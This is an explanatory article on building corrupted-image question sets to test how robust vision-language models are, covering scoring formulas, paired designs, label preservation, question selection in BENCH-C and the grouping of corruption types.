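# Designing Corrupted Image Sets for Testing Visual Question Answering

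## What is a corrupted question set, and what is it meant to show?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image, such as what colour a car is, how many people are waiting at a bus stop, or which word is printed on a label. Most VQA systems today are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. People use them to assist blind users, process documents and support medical diagnosis. Researchers mostly test them on clean, good-quality images, but cameras in daily use also produce blurred, dark, foggy and heavily compressed ones.

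A corrupted question set is an existing VQA dataset whose images have been damaged with software, while the questions and recorded answers stay the same. Researchers run a model on both the clean and the damaged images and count how many correct answers it loses. In this literature, a corruption is any software operation that degrades an image without regard to the model under test. Common examples are blur, added noise, artificial fog and strong JPEG compression.

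### From a clean file to a scored answer

In an invented test item, a photograph shows a shop front with three signs. The question is "How many signs are there?", the options are two, three, four and five, and the recorded answer is three. The tester sends the clean photograph and the question to a VLM, which outputs "There are three signs." A small program called the answer extractor matches this output to the option "three". That option agrees with the recorded answer, so the item scores 1.

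Clean accuracy is the share of all questions that score 1 in this way. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, write it as

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g(M(I_i,Q_i)) = y_i\right]$$

where $M$ is the model, $I_i$ and $Q_i$ are the image and question of item $i$, $y_i$ is the recorded answer, $g$ is the answer extractor, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

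Now the software applies motion blur to the image of the shop front, and the tester sends the blurred copy with the same question and the same four options. This time the model's answer is two signs, and the item scores 0. Most corruptions come in several strengths, called severity levels, which are numbered 1 to 5 in many sets and named low, mid and high in others. One corruption at one severity level, such as motion blur at level 3, is a condition. The tester runs every question this way to get the accuracy under that condition. The drop is clean accuracy minus this figure, in percentage points. A model that gets 88% right on clean images and 80% under motion blur has a drop of 8 points.

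Some corruptions have a random part, such as where the noise falls, so Saxena and colleagues fix the random seed for each sample. The same image at the same level then always gives the same damaged file.

Datasets with free-form answers need a different scoring rule. In VQAv2, a widely used dataset, several people answered each question, and they do not always agree. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, 2024) uses the dataset's standard formula, which divides the number of people who gave the model's answer by three and caps the score at 1. An answer that two people gave scores two thirds. The rest of the procedure is the same.

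### Why the same question appears twice

In a paired design, the tester asks each question once with the clean image and once with the damaged one, so only the image changes. If a tester instead compared 1,000 clean photographs with 1,000 different photographs taken in fog, the second group might contain harder questions or emptier streets, and the difference in accuracy would mix those effects with the effect of the fog. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) say they hold the question and the options fixed in their test set, BENCH-C, because this makes a change in the answers easier to attribute to the damage.

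Pairs also show how many answers changed in each direction, which the drop alone does not. An answer can go from right to wrong (a harmful flip) or from wrong to right (a helpful flip), and the drop is the number of harmful flips minus the number of helpful ones, divided by the number of questions. If a model has 80 harmful flips and 30 helpful ones on 1,000 questions, the drop is 5 percentage points, though 110 answers have changed between right and wrong. A model with 50 harmful flips and no helpful ones has the same drop but is much more stable.

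Helpful flips do occur in practice. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that performance sometimes improves when the image gets worse, for whole models and tasks as well as for single questions. Such a gain does not necessarily mean better vision. Sui and colleagues found that mild corruptions could raise accuracy while making the probabilities that models assign to the answer options less reliable.

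### The pattern set by ImageNet-C

The method comes from image classification, the older task of naming the object in a picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The types fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 conditions. Most of the types also occur in real photographs. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, defocus blur appears when the lens is out of focus, and frost appears when ice crystals coat the lens.

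Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed the list of corruptions in ImageNet-C partly to keep research groups from choosing the ones that their own methods handle well. They also told researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how classifiers perform on damage that is new to them. They saved the images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even a picture in the Gaussian noise condition has some compression damage.

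The format caught on because its results showed that accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to how much accuracy a classifier would lose when the images were corrupted. AlexNet, an early neural network for classification, got 43.5% of the clean images wrong, and the later ResNet-50 only 23.9%. ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on the corrupted images. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress between the two in reducing the loss from clean to corrupted images.

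### Average damage and deliberate attack

Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

In words: draw a corruption $c$ from the set $C$, apply it to an image $x$ from the dataset $D$, and take the probability that the classifier $f$ still gives the right label $y$, averaged over the corruptions. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, which is about the worst case:

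$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is a distortion added to the pixels and $b$ is a small limit on its size. An attacker searches for the distortion that most harms this particular classifier. Ishmam and colleagues extend both definitions to VQA, where the attacker may alter the question as well as the image, but they measure only the average.

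Corruption tests and adversarial attacks test different things. Fog added by software is the same whichever model receives the image, whereas an attacker adapts the distortion to the model. A model could therefore do well in all 75 ImageNet-C conditions and still fail on an image that looks almost untouched. The two kinds of robustness can be related, though. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial attacks still made a classifier much steadier under ordinary small changes to the image, even though attackers had already bypassed it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) covers both kinds of distortion and reports them separately.

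The term "worst-case drop" can mislead. Saxena and colleagues use it for the largest drop among 133 conditions that they chose in advance. On one of their datasets, it ranges from 26.3 to 33.9 points depending on the model. They didn't search for a distortion that would defeat the model, so the figure doesn't show what an attacker could do.

### What a question changes

A question usually depends on part of the picture, whereas a class label applies to the whole. Blur that makes the shop signs illegible makes "What is the name of the shop?" unanswerable but does not affect "Is it daytime?". The drop in performance therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the corruption. To show this, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, sorted the questions in their set, MLLM-IC, into 34 capabilities. The paper's supplement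 reports that for one model, DeepSeek-VL, the drop between the mildest and the strongest blur was 0.25 on questions about recognising objects and their parts and 0.17 on questions about spatial perception.

The other complication is that a model can often guess the answer from the text alone. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the images from two multiple-choice datasets (the no-image baseline). Most questions in MMBench depend on seeing the picture, while MMMU-Pro has harder, exam-like questions with ten options. On MMBench, their nine main models scored between 85% and 91% with clean images and between 38% and 45% with no image (calculated from their results). On MMMU-Pro, the no-image scores ranged from about 20% to 27%, where random guessing would give 10%.

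Even a corruption that completely destroys the image is unlikely to reduce accuracy to zero. The largest drop to expect is roughly the difference between accuracy with clean images and accuracy with no image, which Saxena and colleagues call visual gain. For Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, visual gain is 48.2 points on MMBench and 7.1 on MMMU-Pro. A 5-point drop would therefore be a small part of the image's contribution on MMBench but most of it on MMMU-Pro.

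*Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar check in its list of corruptions, a "blank" condition that turns every pixel white. This differs slightly from the no-image baseline because the model still receives a picture.

### Published designs

Five of the six sets in the table are used to score a model's answers. The sixth belongs to a 2026 competition, M-VQA Challenge's *Machine-oriented Visual Media Quality Assessment*, in which entrants predict how accurately a group of VLMs will answer questions about each damaged image.

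| Set | Corruption types | Severity levels | Conditions | Questions and images before corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 20 | 5 (blank image: 1) | 96 | VQAv2: 26,300 questions, 5,000 images; GQA: 12,600 questions, 398 images |
| Ishmam and colleagues | 14 | 5 | 70 | 16,000 questions, 3,000 images |
| MLLM-IC, Qiu and colleagues | 40 | 5 | 200 | about 20,000 questions (arithmetic) |
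| VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues | 49 | 3 for 42 types, on/off for 7 | 133 | 869 questions from MMBench, 532 from MMMU-Pro |
| BENCH-C, Sui and colleagues | 19 | 5 | 95 | 849 questions |
| M-VQA Challenge | 30 | 5 (numbered 4 to 8) | 30 damaged copies of each image | 400 images, one question each |

The MLLM-IC figure is calculated from its reduced version, which has 50 questions for each of the 34 capabilities and makes up 8.4% of the full set. The VLM-RobustBench results quoted here come from a version of the paper that covers 11 models. The ICML 2026 version covers 15, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini, with the same 133 conditions.

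Multiplying the number of questions by the number of conditions gives the number of answers each model must produce. Ishmam and colleagues need 1.12 million answers on corrupted images from each model, and BENCH-C needs 80,655. Saxena and colleagues say they used only a fifth of each source dataset to keep the full run of conditions manageable.

The sets also differ in whether each image goes through every condition. In MMD-Bench, which *CLEAR* (2026) introduces, each image goes through all 16 corruption types at all three levels, making 48 damaged copies. The M-VQA organisers list 30 copies of each image for 30 types and five levels, so each image apparently gets each type at only one level. This saves a great deal of computation, but anyone comparing level 4 blur with level 8 blur is comparing different photographs and loses the benefit of pairing.

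### Ranking, measuring and predicting

People use the scores from these sets to support three kinds of claim, and the claims need different evidence.

The least demanding conclusion to support is a ranking, that model A withstands corruption better than model B. If both models answer the same questions about the same damaged files, many faults in the set affect both alike. The ranking still depends on whether the tester measures accuracy under corruption or the share of clean accuracy lost. In the results of Ishmam and colleagues, LLaVA-13B has the highest accuracy on clean images (0.798) and the highest average under corruption (0.725). ViLT, an older and less accurate model, drops from 0.713 to 0.657, losing 7.8% of its clean accuracy compared with 9.2% for LLaVA-13B. Someone choosing a model for a foggy harbour would presumably want LLaVA-13B, which gets more answers right on both clean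 and corrupted images, while someone studying what makes models stable might learn more from ViLT.

A claim about the size of the drop also requires questions that represent some larger body of questions. Saxena and colleagues sampled MMBench at random within each category, so their drops are reasonable estimates for the part of MMBench that they sampled from. BENCH-C can't be used this way because Sui and colleagues started with 4,000 questions and kept the 849 that best combined variety with sensitivity to corruption. They measured sensitivity by how much the answers of three small VLMs changed across severity levels. This selection makes for a sharper comparison between models, which was their aim, but the drop on the selected questions is likely to be larger than the drop on the datasets they came from.

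The size of a drop in score also means little unless the condition is stated. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMBench, 88% of the corruptions at low severity lowered the score by at most one point, while the worst condition lowered it by 26.3 points.

The most ambitious claim for a corrupted question set is that it predicts how a model will behave in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency, yet their summary score gives all 15 types equal weight, and no real camera encounters them equally often. Software blur also may not resemble real blur closely enough. The MLLM-IC supplement calls the gap between synthetic and real corruptions uncertain, mostly for lack of a suitable set of real ones. A year later, in *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, the same group (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argued that current tests greatly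 under-represent the difficulties of natural damage, and offered 1,153 questions about photographs that were already noisy, blurred or obscured by weather when taken. The M-VQA organisers planned a different check, in which the best entries from the software-damaged rounds would have to predict whether real robotic arms succeed or fail at their tasks.

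## Which questions keep the same right answer after the image is corrupted?

Because a corrupted question set reuses the answers of the clean dataset, its scores depend on label preservation: the recorded answer must still be right for the damaged image, and a viewer must still be able to work it out from that image. Where either condition fails, a model can lose the point without having made an error. Some invented examples:

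| Operation | Question | Recorded answer | What the damaged image shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | On which side of the door is the bicycle? | Left | A bicycle on the right |
| Hue shift | What colour is the car? | Red | A yellow-green car |
| Occlusion | What is the man holding? | An umbrella | A grey patch over his hands |
| Blur | Which word is on the label? | Sugar | A grey smear |

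After the flip or the hue shift, the image supports a different answer, so a model that describes it correctly scores 0 against the original answer. The bicycle is still on the left in the real street, but nobody could tell that from the flipped file alone. The patch and the blur remove the evidence, so the model can only guess or decline to answer. Many other questions about the same pictures keep their answers, such as "How many wheels does the car have?" after a flip or a hue shift.

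Whether a question keeps its right answer also depends on the strength of the corruption. Saxena and colleagues shift hue by 10, 40 or 90 degrees around the colour wheel. A red car stays red at 10 degrees but turns orange at 40 and yellow-green at 90, so "What colour is the car?" keeps its answer only at the lowest level.

Even a low-severity corruption can erase the text that a question depends on. Solarisation inverts every pixel brighter than a threshold, which the low setting in VLM-RobustBench puts at 200 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. By the usual definition of the operation, white paper then turns black while black print stays black, leaving little of the text except the grey edges of the letters. Saxena and colleagues report an average drop of 5.6 points on MMBench at this setting and present it as a mild corruption doing surprising harm. Some of that harm may come from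 lost text in questions about documents, charts and signs.

Labels that the corruption has made wrong can also distort a ranking, because they penalise the more accurate model. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something is on the left or the right, and the tester flips every image horizontally but keeps the old answers. A model that answers 95 questions correctly on the clean images and 95 on the flipped ones scores only 5 on the flipped set. A model that ignores the image and guesses scores about 50 both times, so it appears perfectly robust.

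### Flips and colour inversion

VLM-RobustBench contains seven operations that are either on or off. On MMBench, the three most harmful are vertical flip (an average drop of 10.3 points across nine models), colour inversion (10.1) and horizontal flip (6.9). Saxena and colleagues conclude that VLMs rely strongly on things being the usual way up, and recommend adding flips to the training data.

The drops alone can't support that conclusion, because the original answers to some questions are no longer right once the image is changed. Suppose 50 of the 869 MMBench questions depended on left and right, and a model answered 45 of them correctly on the original images. A horizontal flip would then lower its score by 5.2 points, most of the 6.9-point drop, even if it answered every question correctly for the flipped image. The paper doesn't report how many such questions there are, so the true share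 could be much smaller or larger. A flip can also change the answers to questions that don't mention left or right. For example, a clock showing three o'clock appears to show nine, and east and west swap places on a map.

Other failures on flipped images are real weaknesses in the model, because a patient person can still read a mirrored shop sign and recognise an upside-down dog.

One person could separate the two kinds of failure for one model in an afternoon by looking through the list of answers that went from right to wrong and marking the questions whose right answer has changed. Averaged over the nine models, horizontal flip turned 9.0% of answers from right to wrong, or about 78 questions per model. Vertical flip did so for 12.4% (about 108 questions) and inversion for 12.1% (about 105).

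The other on/off operations give a rough idea of what such a check would find for inversion. Greyscale removes colour, and channel swap exchanges the red, green and blue components. Both should ruin many of the questions that ask for a colour, yet each lowers the MMBench score by only 3.2 points. Changed colour answers therefore probably explain about a third of the 10.1 points lost to inversion. Model error seems to explain most of the rest, but not all of it, since inversion also swaps light and dark, which may change the answer to "Is it day or night?"

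If the corruption changes the answer and the new answer is known, the tester can correct the answer file instead of discarding the question. After a horizontal flip, the tester changes "left" to "right", and the question then tests whether the model looked at the flipped image. Answers to flipped training images also need correcting, because uncorrected ones would teach a model to confuse left and right.

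### The case of "upsample"

The largest drops in VLM-RobustBench come from "upsample", which enlarges the image by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6 and fills in the new pixels by blending neighbouring ones (interpolation). At a factor of 6, it causes every model's worst-case drop on MMBench, even though enlargement should remove very little detail.

Shrinking the image does far less harm in the same tests. The strongest "downsample" setting reduces width and height to 15%, leaving about 2% of the pixels, and each model family's average drop was between 4.9 and 9.7 points. It would be strange for models to handle this loss but fail on images that keep all their pixels.

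A likely explanation is that the software crops the enlarged image to its original size, keeping only the middle. The table shows how much of the picture would remain in that case.

| Enlargement | Share of the picture left after a central crop | Drop on MMBench, nine models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44% | 1.8 to 4.5 points |
| 3 times | 11% | 11.8 to 18.9 points |
| 6 times | 2.8% | 26.3 to 33.9 points |

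The pattern fits, and the result for Gemma-3-12B makes the alternative hard to believe. By default, Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels before encoding it. A whole picture enlarged six times would reach the encoder in almost the same form as the original, yet this model lost 32.1 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that interpolation disrupts the small patches that these models divide an image into. That might explain the loss in a model that takes images at full size, but not a 32-point loss in one that shrinks them first.

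Still, none of this proves that the images were cropped. The paper gives the enlargement factors but not the size of the finished images. The authors promise to release their evaluation code, which would settle the question. Until someone checks it, the 34-point figure is weak evidence that VLMs are fragile under resizing. If the images were cropped, the figure mostly measures how many questions a model can answer from the middle 3% of a picture.

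A hidden crop once distorted the corruption results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. RobustBench enlarged the ImageNet-C images from 224 to 256 pixels and then cut out the central 224, which discarded about 23% of each picture, even though the images were already the right size. The ranking changed when the maintainers removed this step in May 2022.

The cheapest protection is to save a few dozen damaged files, with their dimensions, and look at them before running any model.

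### Checking answerability with people

In the lay summary of the ICML 2026 version, Saxena and colleagues write that small image changes "that humans would easily tolerate" may sharply reduce a model's performance. They count resizing and turning an image upside down among these mild changes, but the March version of the paper reports no test with people.

In such a test, each participant gets a corrupted image with its question and answer options, plus the option "I can't tell from this picture". No participant sees the clean version first or the same photograph under two corruptions, because they could then answer from memory. Three people answer each item. If most choose the recorded answer, it is still correct. If most agree on a different option, the answer has changed, and the tester can correct the label. If most can't tell, or all three disagree, the image has probably lost the evidence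 needed to answer the question.

Two comparison groups of people are worth the extra cost. One answers the same questions with the clean images, so that wrong answers recorded in the original dataset aren't blamed on the corruption. The other sees only the text, because people can guess from the wording, as models do, and a lucky guess would make a ruined image seem usable.

Checking every question under every condition is impractical, since 869 questions and 133 conditions with three answers each would require almost 347,000 answers. Sampling 50 questions for each of the 49 operations, at the highest severity only, reduces this to 7,350 answers, or about 31 hours of work at 15 seconds each. A label that stays correct at the highest severity is usually correct at lower ones too, although the solarisation example is a reason to spot-check those as well. Even if all 50 questions for an operation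 pass, up to about 6% of the labels under that operation could still be wrong.

People are also an imperfect standard, because a participant may answer "I can't tell" when the file still contains the answer. The strongest darkening in VLM-RobustBench leaves a tenth of the original brightness. The result looks almost black on a screen, but the file still has about 26 levels of brightness that software can use. Under this condition, the nine models changed only 2.5% to 6.6% of their answers from right to wrong.

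The tester then has to decide whether to keep the questions that the corruption has made unanswerable. Removing them gives a fairer measure of the model's own errors, since every remaining question has an answer that someone can see. But a blind user with a smeared lens is left without a correct answer whether the model made a mistake or the picture was unreadable. The tester can cover both concerns by reporting the drop in accuracy twice, once for all questions and once for those whose original answers still hold. The unanswerable questions can also be used to test whether a model reports that it can't see the answer, but this needs a different scoring rule.

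### The no-image baseline and visual gain

Some questions keep the same right answer after the image is corrupted but don't test the effect of corruption, because the model can answer them without the image. The no-image baseline measures how often this happens, and visual gain, which is clean accuracy minus that baseline, measures how much the images contribute. Saxena and colleagues found an average visual gain across nine models of 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, equivalent to about 406 more correct answers on MMBench's 869 questions and 63 more on MMMU-Pro's 532.

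Dividing a drop in score by the visual gain can reverse a conclusion. Saxena and colleagues call this ratio relative corruption error. Horizontal flip lowers scores by 6.9 points on MMBench and 3.6 on MMMU-Pro, and they take such differences as a sign that changes in orientation hurt perception far more than reasoning. As a share of the average visual gain, however, the drop is smaller on MMBench (15%) than on MMMU-Pro (30%).

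They interpret a low visual gain as a sign that the text alone is enough to solve many of the questions. The gain could also be low because the questions require the picture and the model can't make use of it. The nine models get only 36% of MMMU-Pro right even with clean images. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, gets 50.0%, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version of the same model. It also loses 23.1 points under the strongest "upsample", while the ordinary version loses about 9. The questions are identical, so the stronger model apparently gets more out of the images. Visual gain therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and testers should measure it again for every new model.

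The no-image baseline can also be too low, because a model given a question without its picture may refuse to answer. The answer extractor then finds no option letter and scores the response 0, whereas a blind guess among four options would be right a quarter of the time. The lower baseline inflates the visual gain, so the tester should count refusals separately or instruct the model to guess.

The same runs can identify individual questions that don't need the image. One correct blind answer proves little, because a guess among four options is often right. If the tester runs the question four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, four independent guesses would all be right only 1 time in 256. Questions that several models pass this way are poor choices for a corruption test. It is best to filter with models that won't be in the comparison, so that no model's answers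 affect which questions it is tested on.

### How BENCH-C picks its questions

BENCH-C selects questions by how unstable their answers are when the image is corrupted. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* that most questions in existing datasets get the same answer even when the image is corrupted, and that these questions hide differences between models.

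The pool of 4,000 questions, about 200 for each type of task, came from six multiple-choice datasets, including MMBench and SEED-Bench-2-Plus, a collection of charts, maps and web pages. Three small VLMs, called the selectors, then answered every question under 19 corruption types at five severity levels, which produced 1.14 million answers.

For each question, selector and corruption type there are five answers, one per severity level. The Gini score measures how mixed they are:

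$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2}{1-\frac{1}{K}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that went to option $k$. With four options, it works out as follows:

| Answers at levels 1 to 5 | Gini score |
|---|---|
| B, B, B, B, B | 0 |
| B, B, B, B, C | 0.43 |
| B, B, B, C, C | 0.64 |
| A, B, B, C, D | 0.96 |

A question's discriminative power is the average over all 19 corruption types and all three selectors. Sui and colleagues removed every question with an average of exactly zero. They then picked from the rest one at a time, each time taking the question with the highest sum of discriminative power and distance from the questions already picked, where distance measures how much the image and text content differ. Finally, they kept the questions whose sum was above the mean. This left 849 questions, or 21% of the pool, about 30% of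 which come from SEED-Bench-2-Plus.

The Gini score uses neither the recorded answer nor the selector's answer on the clean image. If a selector chooses B on the clean image and C at all five levels of blur, the score for blur is 0, even though every level changed the answer. A selector that switches between two wrong options gets a high score. The method measures how much the answers vary across levels, which only partly reflects how much damage the corruption does.

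Selecting for discriminative questions may also favour those whose labelled answer can no longer be seen in the corrupted image. When blur erases the text on a map, a small model has to guess, and its guesses may well differ from level to level. The question then looks highly discriminative, although nobody could answer it from the blurred copies. Web pages, maps and charts, which contain a lot of small text, are among the five largest categories in BENCH-C. Sui and colleagues describe no check with people, so it isn't clear how many of the 849 questions this affects. A human check matters more in a set built this way than in a random sample.

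The selection also depends on the choice of selectors. A leave-one-selector-out test can measure this dependence by repeating the selection with only two of the three selectors, then checking how many questions stay and whether the tested models keep their ranking. None of the selectors is among the 13 models that Sui and colleagues compare, so at least no model is tested on questions chosen for its own instability.

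### What selection gains and what it costs

Suppose a pool has 4,000 questions, and 3,000 of them get the same answer from every model in every condition. Under some corruption, model A loses 200 correct answers and model B loses 300. These drops are 5 and 7.5 points on the full pool, but 20 and 30 points on the 1,000 questions whose answers can change. The gap between the models is 100 answers either way, so running only those 1,000 questions gives the tester about equally strong statistical evidence from a quarter of the questions. With perfect selection, 849 questions would provide as much evidence as almost 3,400 random ones.

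Selection is less efficient in practice, because a question that makes a billion-parameter model's answers unstable may not do the same to a larger model's. Sui and colleagues show that their 849 questions have much higher Gini scores than the pool, which follows from how they chose them. A direct comparison with 849 random questions would be needed to tell whether their set separates the 13 tested models better.

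Because of this selection, the average drop no longer estimates the drop on the source datasets. Multiplying it by 849/4,000 wouldn't correct this, because that assumes a drop of exactly zero on every excluded question, and many were excluded for being too similar to others or for falling just below the mean. The pool also isn't a random sample of the six datasets, since it has roughly equal numbers of questions for each type of task. Sui and colleagues also weight each question by its discriminative power when they average the results, so a question with a score of 0.6 counts three times as much as one with a score of 0.2. They are right to call BENCH-C a stress test.

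BENCH-C would also benefit from a no-image baseline. Sui and colleagues observe that the models with the highest clean accuracy tend to lose the most accuracy under corruption. Qwen2.5-VL starts at 66.7% and loses 11.5 points on average, while Emu3-Chat starts at 35.2% and loses 4.1. They suggest that stronger models rely on fine detail, which corruption destroys. A simpler explanation is that Emu3-Chat is not far above guessing and so has little accuracy to lose. If both models scored 25% without the image, Emu3-Chat would have lost the larger share of the accuracy it gained from the image, 40% compared with 28% for Qwen2.5-VL.

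## Which kinds of corruption should the set contain?

Software can corrupt an image in countless ways, but a tester can run only a few dozen. The choice of corruptions affects both the average drop in accuracy and the ranking of the models. Designers usually start from corruption families, groups of corruptions with a similar effect or cause, and try to cover each family.

### What each family does to the pixels

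The table lists the main families, each with the strongest setting that Saxena and colleagues use for one of its members.

| Family | Effect on the pixels | Example at high severity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Adds random errors to individual pixels | 8% of pixels turn black or white |
| Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbours | A smear 15 pixels long |
| Weather | Lays a partly transparent pattern over the picture | Fog at full intensity |
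| Compression and pixelation | Discards fine detail block by block | JPEG at quality 20 |
| Geometry | Moves pixels to new positions | Rotation by 30 degrees |
| Occlusion | Hides part of the picture behind a patch | A patch over a quarter of the area |
| Colour and tone | Changes pixel values but not their positions | A tenth of the original brightness |
| Resolution | Changes the number of pixels | Width and height reduced to 15% |
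| Overlays | Draws text, a watermark or a border on top | Letters in a 72-pixel font |

Corruptions in the same family can work quite differently. *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) describes the types of noise. Gaussian noise is equally strong across the image. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at the sensor and is most visible in dark areas. Speckle noise grows with pixel brightness, so it hides more detail in bright areas. Impulse noise turns a few scattered pixels black or white and leaves the rest unchanged.

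Types of blur differ in how they spread light across the image. Defocus blur spreads each point into a disc, and motion blur spreads it along a line. Zoom blur averages the picture with slightly enlarged copies of itself, so the smear gets longer towards the edges. Glass blur swaps nearby pixels at random.

The families also remove different evidence. Blur erases small print but leaves large shapes, while an elastic transform bends outlines but keeps the colours. A patch removes everything beneath it and nothing else, so its effect depends on whether it covers the object the question is about. Overlays probably matter more for a VLM than for an image classifier, because a VLM can read the added words and may mistake them for part of the scene.

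### The same corruption in different families

Published sets group corruptions into different families, and several operations change family from one set to the next. Ishmam and colleagues sort 14 types into six families. Saxena and colleagues sort 42 graded types into nine and put seven on/off operations in a tenth. Usama and colleagues use the four families of ImageNet-C for their 19 types.

| Corruption | Ishmam and colleagues | Saxena and colleagues | Usama and colleagues |
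|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic transform | Physical | Geometric | Digital |
| Contrast | Image attribute | Colour/tone | Digital |
| Saturation | Image attribute | Colour/tone | Digital |
| Spatter (splashes on the lens) | Physical | Weather | Weather |

An average for "digital corruptions" therefore covers only JPEG compression and pixelation in two of these sets, but five types in the other. Anyone comparing family averages across papers should first check which corruptions each family includes.

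VLM-RobustBench also classifies some corruptions oddly. It counts solarisation as a resolution corruption, although solarisation leaves the number of pixels unchanged. At least 15 of the 49 types change colour or tone, counting the ten graded types in that class and five of the seven on/off operations. The strongest saturation setting removes all colour, so it nearly duplicates the separate greyscale operation.

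A corruption's family is also a poor guide to how much harm it does. Ishmam and colleagues found that shot noise lowered the six models' accuracy by an average of 23.6% relative to clean images, while speckle noise lowered it by only 10.9%. Zoom blur lowered it by 22.1% and defocus blur by 13.6%. These gaps may be partly due to how strongly each corruption was applied, but a designer who uses one type of noise to represent all of them could still misjudge the harm by a factor of two.

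A corruption's name can also mislead about its mechanism. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found that glass blur affected the classifiers they trained more like noise than like blur, probably because it shuffles pixels (*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, 2021).

### Measuring whether two corruptions overlap

*Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) groups corruptions by experiment instead of by appearance. It counts two corruptions as overlapping if training a network on one also makes it more robust to the other.

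The test needs three copies of the same network. One trains on clean images only, and each of the others also trains on images with one of the two corruptions. The tester then measures what share of its clean accuracy each network keeps under each corruption. With invented figures for noise and blur:

| Network trained on | Share kept under noise | Share kept under blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 50% | 50% |
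| Noise | 80% | 56% |
| Blur | 53% | 70% |

Training on blur improves the result under blur by 20 points, and training on noise improves it by 6, which is 0.3 of the possible gain. Under noise, training on noise brings 30 points and training on blur brings 3, or 0.1. The overlapping score is the average of the two ratios, here 0.2. In symbols,

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

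where $R^{m}_{c}$ is the share of its clean accuracy that network $m$ keeps under corruption $c$, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the networks trained on $c_1$ and $c_2$, and $s$ is the network trained on clean images. Two nearly identical types of noise would score close to 1.

Laugros and colleagues computed this score for all 780 pairs among 40 corruptions. They then used a clustering program to group corruptions with similar profiles, where a profile is the list of a corruption's overlaps with all the others. They raised the number of clusters until the average correlation between profiles in the same cluster passed 0.5, which happened at six. Five of the clusters make visual sense: spatial transformations, blurs, lighting changes, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. The sixth is a mix of corruptions that overlap much less.

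Repeating this with VLMs would mean retraining a large model dozens of times, but the check that Laugros and colleagues ran on their clusters requires no training. They measured how much accuracy each of 21 existing classifiers lost under each corruption. Across the classifiers, the losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions were in the same cluster and 0.10 when they were in different clusters.

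A VQA tester can look for overlap between corruptions by comparing the score drops of models that have already been tested. VLM-RobustBench puts pixelation in the digital class and downsampling in the resolution class, but at high severity the four model families rank in the same order on both. InternVL3.5 loses the most (13.0 points under pixelation and 9.7 under downsampling), followed by Gemma 3 (11.4 and 8.8), Molmo2 (8.3 and 6.7) and Qwen3-VL (6.1 and 4.9). Four families are too few to prove an overlap, but a designer short of computing time could reasonably leave out one of the two corruptions.

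### Number of categories, balance and size

Laugros and colleagues then asked which selections of corruptions best predict how classifiers handle pictures that software has not altered. They used five test sets of such pictures, including sketches, artistic renditions, and objects photographed from unusual angles. For each design, they drew 1,000 random selections and calculated how closely the loss on each selection correlated, across the 21 classifiers, with the loss on each of the five sets.

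| Clusters covered | Types from each | Total types | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

Covering more clusters helped even when the total number of corruption types stayed the same. Six types from six clusters did almost as well as twelve types from four, and required half as much testing. Adding more types to every cluster also helped, but by less each time.

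To test balance, they started with two corruption types from each cluster, then swapped some so that certain clusters were represented more than others. The mean correlation fell from 0.740 for the balanced selections to 0.680 for the most lopsided ones, but small imbalances hardly changed it.

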